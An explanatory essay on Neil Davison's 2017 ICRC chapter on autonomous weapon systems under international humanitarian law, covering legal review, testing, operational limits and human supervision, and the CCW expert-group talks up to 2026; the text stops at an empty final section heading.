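# Neil Davison's 2017 legal analysis of autonomous weapon systems under international humanitarian law

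## What the chapter is and whom it says the law binds

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties to a war may fight it. Davison (2017), in *Autonomous weapon systems under international humanitarian law*, applied IHL to weapons that find and attack targets by themselves once a person has switched them on. He concluded that the law binds people, not machines, and that people must therefore keep enough control over such a weapon to make the legal judgements an attack requires.

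Neil Davison wrote the 14-page chapter as scientific and policy adviser in the arms unit of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation with a mandate to promote and strengthen IHL. The ICRC cannot make law or bind States to its reading of the treaties, but it has long advised governments on what the treaties mean for new weapons. It first raised concerns about autonomous weapons in 2011. Davison drew on papers it had published since then, including a 2015 report on contemporary armed conflicts and an April 2016 submission to States.

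Davison's chapter is the legal contribution to *Perspectives on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Nakamitsu, Arkin and colleagues, 2017), a collection that also covers security, robotics, ethics and military affairs. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA, 2017) published the collection for officials and others who work on disarmament, with a notice that the views are the authors' own and not necessarily the UN's. The chapter stays close to what the ICRC had already told governments, but the notice means it is neither UN doctrine nor a formal ICRC position.

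The occasion for the chapter was a meeting in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict or prohibit particular weapons, such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its parties act by consensus, so a single objection can stop a proposal. They discussed autonomous weapons informally from 2014 to 2016, then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, open to all parties, for formal talks. According to IAI, an Italian international affairs institute, 86 countries attended the group's first meeting, from 13 to 17 November 2017, along with the ICRC and more than 60 civil society groups. The Permanent Representation of Italy to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) reported that on 4 September 2026 the group agreed on basic elements for a possible instrument. But a conference of the parties that November failed to open treaty negotiations,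 as Løvold (2026) described in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The most important rules here are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Türkiye have not joined it. In *Out of the Loop*, Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) treat most of the Protocol's rules on attacks as customary law too, which binds States whether or not they have joined the treaty.

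Distinction (articles 48, 51 and 52) requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Attackers also may not target fighters who are out of action, for instance because they are wounded or surrendering. Article 52 defines a military objective partly by what an object contributes to military action "in the circumstances ruling at the time", so a farmhouse can become a military objective when a gun crew moves in and stop being one when the crew leaves.

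Proportionality (articles 51(5)(b) and 57(2)(a)(iii)) prohibits an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The test is based on expected harm rather than actual harm. In Schmitt and Thurnher's example, an attacker reasonably expects five civilian deaths but unpredictably causes fifteen. The attack was lawful under this rule if five deaths were not excessive. The rule also sets no fixed ratio of harm to advantage. Five expected deaths weigh differently against destroying a command post early in a war than against destroying the same post once the enemy is in disarray.

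Article 57, on precautions in attack, requires those planning an attack to do what is feasible to verify the target and limit civilian harm. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be disproportionate.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Davison defined an autonomous weapon system as one "that can select... and attack... targets without human intervention". Selecting includes searching, detecting, identifying and tracking; attacking includes neutralising, damaging and destroying. The ICRC calls selecting and attacking targets the "critical functions", a phrase it had used in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2014), its report of a meeting with officials from 21 States and 13 individual experts. A person still launches or activates the weapon, but sensors and software determine what happens between activation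 and impact.

By this definition, armed forces had owned autonomous weapons for years. Davison's examples are missile and rocket defences, "active protection" systems that shoot down projectiles fired at a vehicle, some sentry guns, and certain missiles, torpedoes and loitering munitions (which circle an area until they find a target). He did not think all of these were unlawful, so the broad definition does no harm, since it only sets the scope of the discussion. He proposed to determine the legal limit separately, by looking at the type and degree of human control in each use. A broad definition also includes weapons that have been in use for some time, which makes it possible to study how soldiers already control them.

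Other writers defined autonomous weapons differently, which explains some of the apparent disagreement in this literature. Schmitt and Thurnher excluded supervised defences such as the Patriot missile system, so they could write in 2013 that no fully autonomous weapon had got past the design stage. Sassòli (2014), in *Autonomous Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, was writing about machines that learn or adapt in an open environment, and said that none yet existed.

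Governments have since moved closer to Davison's position. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's draft on what UN documents call lethal autonomous weapons systems, provisionally characterises them as weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. On 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair said that the wording depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. He also distinguished a particular formation selected by personnel from a category of targets from which the system chooses. A system that chooses within a category falls under the characterisation.

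### From human duties to human control

The central argument has four steps.

1. The rules on attacks address the people who plan, decide upon and carry out an attack.
2. Those people cannot transfer their duties, or their accountability, to a machine, a program or a weapon.
3. They must therefore make sure that the weapon, and the way they use it, leave them able to make the legal judgements.
4. Some human control over the weapon's functioning is therefore always necessary, and this may limit how much autonomy is lawful.

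Davison used "control" to mean "translating the intention of the user into the operation of the weapon system". Engineers can build control into the design, commanders can set limits at activation, and operators can supervise afterwards, so control does not require a person to fire the weapon directly.

Davison's example of a problematic weapon is a mobile one that searches a wide area for a long time without supervision or a communication link. The commander who authorised the launch and the operator who activated the weapon will not know exactly where or when it will attack. A bus may have stopped beside the target by the time the weapon strikes. It's hard to see how either of them could judge whether a strike they know so little about would be proportionate, or call it off.

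The first step goes a little beyond the treaty's wording. Article 48 addresses "the Parties to the conflict", and the basic prohibitions in articles 51 and 52 name nobody, stating only that civilians "shall not be the object of attack". Only article 57 singles out those who plan or decide upon an attack. The ICRC closed this gap later in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper of October 2025, by arguing that states and armed groups are abstract entities and can apply the law only through human decisions. That seems right, but it doesn't put every duty on every person. In *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019), a United States working paper for the expert group, American officials pointed out that a chain of command divides the duties. The "user" who must be able to judge may be several people,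 such as a commander, an operator and the staff officers between them.

Hardly anyone contests the second step. The United States' *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), submitted for the group's first meeting, says that "it is persons who must comply with the law of war". CCW States later endorsed a guiding principle that accountability "cannot be transferred to machines", which the United States supported in its *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020).

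The Americans, however, drew a permissive conclusion from the same premise. If the duty falls on people, the weapon itself need not determine whether its target is a military objective or whether the harm would be excessive, just as no one has required homing missiles to do so. This point is compatible with Davison's argument and even strengthens it. Much of the earlier debate was about whether software could weigh civilian harm against military advantage. Schmitt and Thurnher thought that a machine could certainly estimate the harm, since militaries already do so with data and algorithms, but that it would be hard for one to assess the advantage, which depends on context. If Davison is right about the second step, even a machine that did both well would not fulfil the commander's duty.

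### Whether the law requires control as such

The United States also accepts something very similar to the third step. Its *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) says that a commander who uses autonomous functions "must make the legal judgments required by IHL". The United States disagrees with the ICRC on the fourth step. It argues that existing treaties are meant to ensure distinction, proportionality and feasible precautions, and that human control can be a useful means to those ends but "is not, and should not be, an end in itself".

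They added that control and judgement do not always go together. An operator who reflexively presses a button to approve whatever the system recommends has full control of the weapon but exercises almost no judgement. Conversely, a US Air Force system takes control from a pilot who is about to hit the ground and returns it when the danger has passed, which is surely what the pilot wants. The United States therefore prefers the phrase in its own policy, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and regards "appropriate" as deliberately flexible.

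The button example counters the view that a person controls a weapon simply by operating its switch. It is a weak objection to Davison, who counted knowledge of the weapon and its surroundings among the components of control, so an operator who pressed the button by reflex would fail his test too. His definition of control is also very close to the American aim of making machines "effectuate the intention of commanders".

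The point about means and ends is harder to answer. If control only means that the weapon does what its user intends, it is always necessary, but almost trivially so, because nobody can direct a weapon at a lawful target if it doesn't do what they intend. By Davison's own account, the law requires more demanding kinds of control, such as live supervision, in some uses and not in others. His wording wavers accordingly, from saying in the middle of the chapter that human control "may indeed limit" lawful autonomy to saying in the conclusion that "there will be limits". He also reported general agreement among CCW States that "meaningful" or "effective" human control, or "appropriate levels of human judgement", must remain, which groups together phrases that the United States treats as competing.

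American officials also denied that a user must know the target in advance. Their 2019 paper describes a commander who fears rocket attacks and activates a system to shoot down incoming rockets, and another who lays anti-tank mines in a mountain pass. Neither knows of a specific target when doing so. In the United States view, both can comply with distinction if they intend to hit only military objectives and the system is reliable enough at hitting those. They can comply with proportionality if the expected risk to civilians is not excessive, and with precautions by warning air traffic, monitoring the system or using rounds that self-destruct in flight. Davison did not object to rocket defences. It remains an open question how far the American reasoning applies to systems that operate over larger areas and for longer.

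The American position has hardly changed. In a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, the United States maintained that IHL "already provides the applicable framework" of prohibitions and regulations. Türkiye took a similar position when the expert group finished its work in September 2026. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate stated that references to control and human judgement in the agreed text "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL" and do not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. Davison could have agreed with both points, read literally, because he derived control from existing law and never asked for it to be constant. But a State that takes this view can refuse to answer for a lack of human control as such, and a critic would have to show that it broke one of the older rules.

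Scholars who defend the lawfulness of such weapons come closer to Davison's position than one might expect. Schmitt and Thurnher, both then at the US Naval War College, were responding to Human Rights Watch's 2012 call for a ban. They held that a weapon is unlawful in itself only if, given its intended use, a commander could not use it discriminately in any circumstances. A system that cannot tell civilians from combatants may therefore be lawful where there are no civilians. But its users must be able to confine it to that place, and arguably to a period of time, since few areas stay free of civilians permanently. Davison wanted limits on autonomy of this kind. Schmitt and Thurnher derived them from the ordinary rules without a separate principle of human control, which gives some support to the American view that control is a by-product of those rules.

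They also doubted that having a person in the loop guarantees compliance with the law. In 1988 the computers of the USS *Vincennes* correctly showed an Iranian airliner climbing, but the crew believed it was descending to attack and shot it down. The case shows that human judgement is not sufficient for compliance, but it doesn't settle whether the law requires human judgement.

Sassòli, a professor of international law in Geneva, was more hopeful about the machines. He argued that a robot cannot hate or fear, and that because it has no survival instinct it can wait until the last moment to fire. He thought it more reasonable to expect lawful conduct from someone who designs a weapon in a peaceful workplace than from a soldier on the battlefield. This challenges Davison's third step somewhat, because the programmer might then make the decisive judgement months before the attack. But one of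 Sassòli's conditions brings him much closer to Davison's position. The system would need constant updates on the military advantage, since both the status of an object and the proportionality of an attack depend on it, and in practice a person would presumably have to supply them.

The ICRC's fullest answer to all this is in its 2025 position paper, which shifts the emphasis from control to "context-specific human assessment and judgement". The ICRC argued that machines may carry out technical tasks, but people must determine whether an attack is lawful and whether the machine's process is good enough for that attack. Users of an autonomous weapon do not choose the particular person or object that triggers a strike, and probably will not know when or where it will happen. They therefore have to assess every possible strike in advance, for the whole area and period of operation, including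 foreseeable changes. They can do that only if tight constraints keep the number of possible outcomes small. This argument is better than the one from 2017 because it explains why limits are necessary without assuming a separate duty of control, and because it is framed in terms of judgement, as the United States prefers.

How specific the assessment has to be is still disputed, and the answer depends partly on when an attack begins. The ICRC treats each engagement as an attack that starts at activation, because that is the last moment a person can make the assessment, though it concedes that views differ. The United States holds that merely activating a system might not be an attack, and it lets the commander weigh the civilian risk of activation as a whole.

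Suppose a system might fire twenty times in a night, and the commander can foresee one unlikely strike that would be unlawful. Under the American reading, the commander could apparently go ahead after taking feasible precautions, if the overall risk was low enough. Under the ICRC's reading, the commander would have to reduce the area or the hours until that strike was no longer possible. The treaty refers to "expected" civilian harm, which favours the American reading on proportionality. The ICRC's reading is stronger on distinction, since no military advantage can justify directing a strike at a civilian.

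## Reviewing and testing the weapon before use

On either reading, the commander has to know what the weapon will do after activation. Most of that knowledge has to come from the engineers and lawyers who examined the weapon before it reached a military unit.

### What a legal review asks

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a State that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Reviewers start with the treaties that ban or restrict particular weapons. An autonomous system that released a chemical agent would fail at this stage, even if it chose its targets well. Reviewers then apply the general rules, which prohibit weapons that are bound to cause combatants unnecessary suffering or are indiscriminate by nature. A weapon is indiscriminate by nature if users cannot direct it at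 a specific military objective or cannot limit its effects as the law requires.

A weapon can pass those tests and still be unlawful to use where an army plans to use it. Davison wanted reviewers to ask whether forces can use it lawfully "in all circumstances in which it is intended and expected to be used". This is stricter than Schmitt and Thurnher's test, which a weapon passes if a commander could use it discriminately in at least one setting. But it is less strict than it looks, because the State decides what the intended use is. A ministry could approve a system with mediocre target recognition for the open sea and refuse it for towns. The word "expected" makes it harder to describe the use too narrowly, because the review should cover towns if officers know that units will take the weapon there anyway.

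Davison argued that autonomous weapons need a more demanding review than other weapons because their users must judge the target earlier. A soldier with a rifle makes that judgement a moment before firing and can hold back if a child steps out. The user of an autonomous weapon has to make it at activation, perhaps hours before a strike that nobody may be watching. Reviewers therefore need "a very high level of confidence" that the weapon will operate as intended in every foreseeable scenario of use.

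A cruise missile flies for a long time after launch, but its crew has already chosen the target, so reviewers mainly need to establish that the missile goes where the crew sends it. With an autonomous weapon, they also need to establish what it will treat as a target. They have to do this for wartime conditions, which the ICRC considers inherently less favourable to reliability than peacetime, since the enemy may hack the system, feed its sensors false signals or set out decoys.

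### Predictability and reliability

A weapon can be predictable without being reliable, and vice versa. Davison defined predictability as knowledge of how the weapon will function and what effects it will have in given circumstances of use, and reliability as knowledge of how consistently it will function as intended, without failures or unintended effects.

A reliable weapon can still have unpredictable effects. Shells whose fuses fail one time in ten, a rate that thousands of firings have confirmed, are unreliable, but a commander can predict their effects quite well, including roughly how many will be left unexploded. A loitering munition that dives on any radar of a certain type and has never missed in trials is reliable. But if the enemy moves its radars among apartment blocks at night, the user cannot predict where the munition will strike or who will be nearby.

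The machine in the radar example isn't faulty. Davison accounted for such cases by requiring predictability in the weapon's technical performance, in the environment and in the interaction of the two. Reviewers can measure performance on a test range, but because they can't measure a future battlefield, they can only specify the kind of environment for which their results hold.

Davison's definition of reliability is slightly odd because it depends on what is known about the weapon. Under a literal reading, a shell that everyone knows fails one time in ten would count as reliable. He presumably meant something closer to the dictionary definition he quoted beside it, "performing consistently well".

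### The development stage

According to Davison, people begin to control an autonomous weapon when they design and program it. Among other things, they choose its target profile, the pattern (such as a shape, heat signature or radar signal) that will trigger a strike. The ICRC later listed what can go wrong: the profile may not match the legal definition of a military objective, the sensors may misread the scene, the software may trigger at the wrong moment, or the munition may miss. A profile loose enough to fit a lorry carrying pipes could get civilians killed even if everything else works.

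Developers must then test the weapon in realistic environments. The armed forces must write the resulting limits into its instructions, such as where it may operate, how far it may move and for how long. The weapon also needs a technical means for a person to supervise it and switch it off. If users can't monitor a weapon and intervene in time, the ICRC now wants it to have a mechanism that destroys or neutralises it, with a self-deactivation feature as a backup.

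Davison gives the example of a vehicle's "active protection" system. Developers need to test it in the circumstances in which crews will use it, and the armed forces need to set limits so that crews activate it only where its effects will be predictable.

A developer might fire rockets at a test vehicle from various distances and angles, and also send birds, debris and passing cars through the sensors' field of view. Suppose the system ignores the cars, but its interceptor scatters dangerous fragments over thirty metres. The instructions should then require crews to keep the system off when civilians or their own infantry are that close. A rocket-propelled grenade fired from a hundred metres away arrives in less than a second, too fast for a crew to veto a particular interception, so legal compliance depends mostly on the tests and the instructions. The off switch helps only if the crew sees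 a crowd gathering and turns the system off in advance.

### How much testing is enough

Davison did not quantify "very high". The simple calculation here only illustrates what meeting a specific figure would require.

If a weapon made no wrongful attacks in 600 independent test encounters where it could have made one, its true error rate could still be as high as about 0.5%, at 95% confidence. This limit comes from the chance of n clean trials in a row, which is (1 − p)ⁿ if the true error rate is p. Setting that chance to 5% gives an upper limit of roughly 3 divided by n. To support a rate below 0.1%, testers would need about 3,000 trials without a wrongful attack. One wrongful attack in the 600 trials would raise the limit to about 0.8%.

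These rates apply to each encounter, so the risk of a mistaken attack grows with each one. A weapon with an error rate of 0.5% that meets 200 civilian vehicles has a 63% chance of attacking at least one of them. With an error rate of 0.1%, the chance is 18%.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the conditions of use. Running the same simulation 600 times with the same software and inputs is closer to one trial than to 600. If 590 of the trials took place in clear weather and ten in fog, ten error-free trials in fog are compatible with an error rate there of up to 26%. If nobody tested the weapon in snow, the trials can't be used to estimate its error rate there. An enemy makes this problem worse because it will look for conditions in which the weapon fails. Limits on where and when forces may use a weapon therefore serve partly to keep it within the conditions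 that the tests covered.

### Systems that learn

Davison wrote that systems whose software sets its own goals, or learns and adapts its functioning, "would arguably be inherently unpredictable". There are good reasons to agree. If a weapon changes its behaviour after testing, even 3,000 trials without a failure don't reliably show how it will behave in use. An enemy could influence what the weapon learns, for example by showing it decoys. And engineers often cannot trace why a machine-learning model produced a particular output, so it's hard for them to infer from test results how the weapon will behave in untested situations.

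In its 2025 position paper, the ICRC went further than Davison, who had written "arguably", and came close to a prohibition. It argued that using a weapon whose output nobody can understand, predict or explain is "tantamount to blind firing". It also considered that weapons that can change how they function after an attack has begun would likely be indiscriminate by nature, and so unlawful everywhere. The ICRC has similar doubts about complex swarms, partly because people can know their behaviour only as a set of probabilities.

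The argument from probabilities would also apply to artillery, since crews know only roughly where each shell will land, yet nobody thinks that this alone makes artillery indiscriminate. A better objection to swarms is that people may not know the probabilities for the environment in which the swarm will operate.

"Learning" can also mean training that ends before testing, as when developers train image-recognition software and then freeze it. Test results for frozen software stay valid as long as the software and the conditions stay the same. The software may still fail on unusual inputs, and because it is opaque, the engineers may not know which ones. That is a reason to test it widely and restrict where forces use it, but calling it "inherently unpredictable" seems too strong.

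Repeated review can deal with software that changes between missions. An army could retrain the software at a depot, test the new version and have lawyers review it before release. The ICRC holds that States must conduct a new review whenever machine learning changes how a weapon selects or attacks targets. This is feasible for an update every few months, although good test results for the old version don't automatically apply to the new one, so much of the testing must be repeated. If a weapon adapts in flight, nobody can review the change before the next strike. Nor can reviewers test whether a weapon pursues its goal lawfully if the weapon will choose that goal later. Davison's claim is convincing for these two kinds of system.

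The December 2025 draft by the expert group, the GGE on LAWS, addresses part of the problem. It says States should ensure that a system cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". This would presumably rule out a weapon that widened its own search area, but it is less clear whether it would rule out one that kept to its assigned mission and gradually learned broader criteria for identifying tanks.

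According to UNODA (2026), the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) presented a report in March 2026 on the procurement of military AI, the stage at which States specify how people and machines will interact, conduct legal reviews and seek assurance about performance. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, has compiled realistic scenarios for land, air and sea, with legal questions attached. Reviewers could use scenarios like these to decide which conditions to test, but they would still need trial data to find out how a particular weapon performs under those conditions.

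### Who checks the reviews

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a State has reviewed a weapon properly. The government that reviews a weapon is usually the one that wants to field it, and Article 36 neither requires States to publish their findings nor creates a body to inspect them. Only a small minority of the Protocol's parties have publicly described a review procedure, and States seldom release results. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the group's September session, Ukraine's delegate pointed out that some parties to the Protocol have no review procedure, while some States outside it have effective ones.

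Honest reviewers can also disagree. The ICRC notes that States differ on what limits existing law places on these weapons, which is one reason it thinks reviews cannot replace international rules. If a small chance of an unlawful strike remained after testing, a reviewer following the American approach might approve a system that a reviewer following the ICRC would restrict further.

The expert group's drafts would fill some of these gaps. Under the December 2025 GGE on LAWS text, States should review new systems and any modifications that have a "significant impact" on target selection or on the weapon's effects. They should also conduct tests, including "realistic simulations". The draft encourages them to share practices voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, wanted to delete "significant" because the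 word invites permissive readings, and to make all provisions that prevent harm legal requirements. By July 2026, according to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the draft also covered testing in "realistic and variable operational environments" and required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability.

Delegates argued over nearly all of this in September. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair said he wanted to limit testing to simulations so that no battlefield would become a testing ground. He also questioned what a "realistic" simulation was, but Australia and Mexico wanted to keep the word "realistic". The United Kingdom asked whether simulations were always necessary if other means could establish performance.

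The British question is fair, since live trials on a range are neither simulation nor combat. Simulations can run thousands of varied trials at little expense, but only under conditions that someone thought to model. Without some requirement for realism, a State could run a huge number of simulations and learn little about how the weapon would perform in war.

Russia objected that predictability, traceability and explainability had no clear meaning. Pakistan's delegate answered in the same United Nations transcript that people can judge a weapon's effects in advance only if they can anticipate its behaviour (predictability), and can rely on that judgement only if the weapon behaves that way consistently (reliability). Investigators need traceability and explainability afterwards, to establish what happened and who was accountable. Davison uses predictability and reliability in the same way.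 Pakistan's distinction also suggests that explainability matters less for deciding whether to launch a weapon than the ICRC's wording implies, since a commander can predict the effects of many weapons without being able to explain how they work.

The chair's revised draft of 3 September replaced vaguer terms such as "substantially" with "material", according to the United Nations transcript for that day. The United Kingdom had proposed a "material impact" as the trigger for a new review because weapons reviewers are familiar with that standard. The draft also ranked explainability below predictability, reliability and traceability, which Chile regretted. Neither change settles how large a software update must be to require a new legal review. With machine learning, even a small change in the code or training data can have a large effect on what the weapon attacks.

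On the final day, Türkiye said that each State would conduct reviews "in accordance with its own obligations", according to the United Nations transcript. The November conference opened no treaty negotiations, so Article 36 is still the clearest binding duty to review a new weapon, but it does not bind Türkiye or the United States.

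## Deciding to activate the weapon and supervising it

A legal review approves a weapon for certain kinds of use. At what Davison called the activation stage, a commander who wants to activate the weapon has to decide whether using it in the current situation falls within that approval. The commander may be planning a specific attack or responding to a general threat over some period, as when a base leaves its rocket defences on overnight.

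### What the commander has to know

Either way, Davison required the commander to understand how the weapon will function in the circumstances and to know enough about the surroundings, especially the risks to civilians. On the technical side, the ICRC has since specified that users need to know what the sensors measure, what the target profile contains, how the weapon might fail and how it reacts to enemy deception. The ICRC compares this to guided bombs. False satellite signals can mislead a GPS-guided bomb, while smoke can defeat a laser-guided one, so a commander who doesn't know which kind the aircraft is carrying can't judge whether it will hit the target.

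Commanders don't have to understand the software itself. In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a 2020 joint report by SIPRI and the ICRC, Boulanin, Davison and two colleagues thought it enough that users can predict what the system will do and the foreseeable consequences. They cautioned, however, that pilots with a shallow understanding of their automated systems have struggled to recover when those systems did something unexpected.

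Knowledge about civilians goes out of date much faster than knowledge about the weapon. Drone footage of an empty road at noon is poor evidence that the road will be empty at six, when people drive home. The ICRC interprets the duty of precautions to mean that commanders must do everything feasible to keep collecting information until launch and, where possible, during the attack. Boulanin and colleagues summed up the standard as "reasonable certainty" about the weapon's effects in the specific environment of use.

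### The seven operational parameters

Davison listed seven parameters that affect whether a weapon will stay within the law once someone has activated it. Developers set most of them in advance, and the commander can set or adjust others at activation. He didn't match them to the legal rules, but the connections are fairly clear.

The weapon's task matters mainly for proportionality, because a commander can't weigh civilian harm against military advantage without knowing what the weapon is meant to achieve. The ICRC gives the example of loitering munitions launched at radars as part of a larger attack on the enemy's air defences. The commander may judge the advantage of each strike in light of the whole attack. If strikes aren't part of a larger attack, the advantage of each one has to justify the civilian harm it causes. This stricter test would presumably apply to an order to destroy any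 armoured vehicle that appears during a given week.

The type of target matters mainly for distinction. A tank or a warship is a military objective by nature and will very probably still be one when the weapon strikes. A lorry that soldiers have requisitioned is a military objective only while they use it, and a weapon that searches for such lorries may also strike similar ones carrying fleeing civilians. People are even harder to distinguish, because a soldier who is putting down a rifle to surrender may look to a sensor much like one who is about to fire it.

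The weapon's force and munitions affect proportionality, since a small charge may destroy a vehicle without hurting the people at a bus stop across the road. They also matter for precautions, because article 57 requires attackers to choose their means of attack with the aim of minimising civilian harm.

The environment affects compliance with all three rules. On a stretch of sea without merchant ships, few civilians could be mistaken for targets or harmed by accident. Armed forces can also change the environment, for example by declaring an exclusion zone for ships and aircraft or by building barriers on land. Warning civilians is one of the precautions in article 57. But fences and warning signs around minefields did not protect civilians well enough, and in 1997 States adopted a treaty banning anti-personnel mines.

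The commander has to foresee more when a weapon moves over a larger area or operates for longer. A weapon that moves over a large area may strike in places the commander knows little about, which makes it harder to estimate who will be nearby (proportionality) and what else might match the target profile (distinction). The longer it operates, the more likely a gun crew will leave a farmhouse, soldiers will surrender or civilians will return. Short missions also make precautions easier, because the commander can check the situation again before each launch.

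The last parameter is the level of human supervision and the ability to intervene. This mainly helps operators meet the duty to cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful, but it can also help them comply with the rules of distinction and proportionality, for example if they see a school bus in time to stop the attack.

The parameters have to be judged together. A week of operation might be acceptable for a weapon that reacts only to the sonar signature of one class of military submarine, but far too long for one that targets lorries.

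Boulanin and colleagues later sorted the parameters into three types of control. Controls on the weapon cover its targets, area, duration and effects, along with fail-safe mechanisms. Controls on the environment keep civilians out of the area or the weapon out of places where civilians live. Controls through human–machine interaction let people supervise the weapon and intervene. Under this scheme, the limits also depend on the users, so two units with the same weapon in the same valley may need different limits if one has well-trained operators and the other has tired operators who are each watching several screens.

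### When someone must be able to intervene

Davison requires supervision only when the weapon's technical performance and the limits set beforehand are not enough to ensure compliance with IHL. In those cases, people must be able to exercise control during the operation stage, while the weapon is selecting and attacking targets. For example, they could watch both the weapon and the target area, with a two-way link that lets them change what it may attack or call off an attack.

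By 2020 the exception to human supervision had become narrow. Boulanin and colleagues thought people would have to supervise the weapon unless its targets and surroundings hardly changed, since changes could make the commander's planning assumptions wrong.

A crew cannot recall an artillery shell, but it usually lands within a minute or two at a place they chose, so the information behind their decision has little time to become outdated. An autonomous weapon may strike hours after it is activated, at a place nobody chose. Article 57 requires attackers to cancel an attack if it "becomes apparent" that it would be unlawful, but this cannot become apparent to them if nobody is watching.

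The ICRC also argues that an attacker can't excuse a missing precaution by saying that the autonomous weapon made it impossible. If a remotely piloted drone could feasibly do the same job and would let an operator hold fire when a child appears, the rules on precautions may require the commander to use the drone. This seems right, but it depends heavily on what counts as feasible. An army whose drones keep losing their radio links to jamming will say that using them isn't feasible.

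### Two contrasting cases

Davison applied this analysis to two weapons near opposite ends of the range. One is an existing type of missile or rocket defence. It performs a single task against a specific type of target, and it stays in one place in a simple environment. It operates for a limited time, and its operator can intervene throughout. With some systems that defend against rockets, artillery and mortars, the operator can check the incoming projectile on a screen and cancel the interception. Davison thought a lawyer might find such a system predictable enough for its operator to ensure compliance.

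The other system carries out several tasks, or adapts its functioning, against different types of targets in a complex environment. It searches a wide area or operates for a long time, and nobody supervises it. In the version Davison used earlier in the chapter, it also has no communication link. He wrote that the conclusion for this system "may be very different".

The two cases differ in almost every parameter, so we can't tell from them which differences matter most. The type of target probably matters a lot. An incoming rocket is a military objective by nature and carries no civilians, so the main dangers are falling debris and mistaking an aircraft for a rocket. Using the same fixed, supervised launcher against vehicles on a road would be much harder to justify.

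To see the effect of a longer search, suppose that the weapon from the testing example above, with its error rate of 0.5% per civilian vehicle, is searching a road used by ten civilian vehicles an hour. The chance of at least one wrongful attack is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the error rate and n is the number of vehicles.

| Length of search | Civilian vehicles met | Chance of at least one wrongful attack |
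|---|---|---|
| 24 minutes | 4 | about 2% |
| 20 hours | 200 | about 63% |

The weapon is equally accurate in both rows. The commander has changed only the time frame.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, so that a mistake about one car doesn't make a mistake about the next more likely. Real errors often have a common cause. For example, a weapon might err only on one night in 200, when fog makes it attack every vehicle it meets. Its average error rate would still be 0.5%, but the chance of a wrongful attack on any given night would fall to 0.5%, whether it met four vehicles or 200. But on the foggy night, it would keep attacking civilian cars until it ran out of munitions or someone stopped it. A limit on the number of strikes would help in that case, but Davison's seven parameters do not include one.

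These figures don't show whether the attack would be proportionate. If the weapon strikes a civilian car it has mistaken for a military one, that is first a problem of distinction. The ICRC considers it indiscriminate to activate a weapon against troop carriers where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it. This seems to apply to the 20-hour search, but lawyers would probably disagree about whether it applies to the 24-minute one.

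Even if a commander counts mistaken strikes as expected civilian harm, the percentages don't account for how many people are in each car, who is near the genuine targets, or what destroying those targets would achieve. A 2% risk of killing a family is harder to justify for one supply lorry than for a launcher about to fire on a town. Boulanin and colleagues argued that it is hard to quantify either the harm or the advantage, or to set a numerical exchange rate between them. A commander can use the calculation to show that a shorter search is safer, but not to determine whether it is safe enough.

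### How supervision fails

Supervision only works if the supervisor can notice a problem, understand it and act before the weapon fires. The crew of a ship under attack from many missiles at once may not have time to do this. Delays in the communication link, which can last from milliseconds to minutes, make supervision harder. With a ten-second delay, a car travelling at 50 km/h is about 140 metres ahead of its position on the operator's screen. Where people are too slow, Boulanin and colleagues wanted stricter limits on the weapon and its environment to compensate.

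An enemy can also jam the link. This is a problem for Davison's test, which calls for supervision where the preset limits are not enough, because losing the link leaves the commander with only those limits. A weapon that needs supervision to be lawful should therefore stop attacking when it loses contact, even though that gives the enemy a reason to jam it. Boulanin and colleagues recommended that commanders plan for jamming by using tighter limits on targets and a fail-safe mechanism.

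The third problem is excessive trust. The more reliable a system seems, the less attention its operators give it, particularly if they have other tasks. When something goes wrong, they may not be able to work out what is happening in time. Boulanin and colleagues blame this inability for two incidents in Iraq in 2003 in which American Patriot air defence systems were involved in attacks on friendly forces. The Patriots' commander afterwards described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The Patriot belongs to the same broad class of missile defences as Davison's favourable case, so having a supervisor doesn't make even that case safe.

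Trusting a system too little can be just as dangerous as trusting it too much. Boulanin and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an airliner even though the ship's computer data were correct.

Over-trust also blurs the line between autonomous and remote-controlled weapons. A system that proposes targets for a person to approve looks remote-controlled, but if the person approves every target by reflex, Boulanin and colleagues would regard it as effectively an autonomous weapon.

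Training helps, and so does giving operators an active part in the search, since people concentrate better when they are looking for something than when they are monitoring. More staff can help too. Boulanin and colleagues cite the researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, who proposed one person for each vehicle, one for each payload and one safety officer. A single armed drone with one payload would need three people, and a swarm of twenty such drones would need 41. Few armies would want to staff a swarm that heavily, so those that buy one will probably use far fewer people to supervise it and have to rely on other limits.

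### Limits in current practice and in the rolling text

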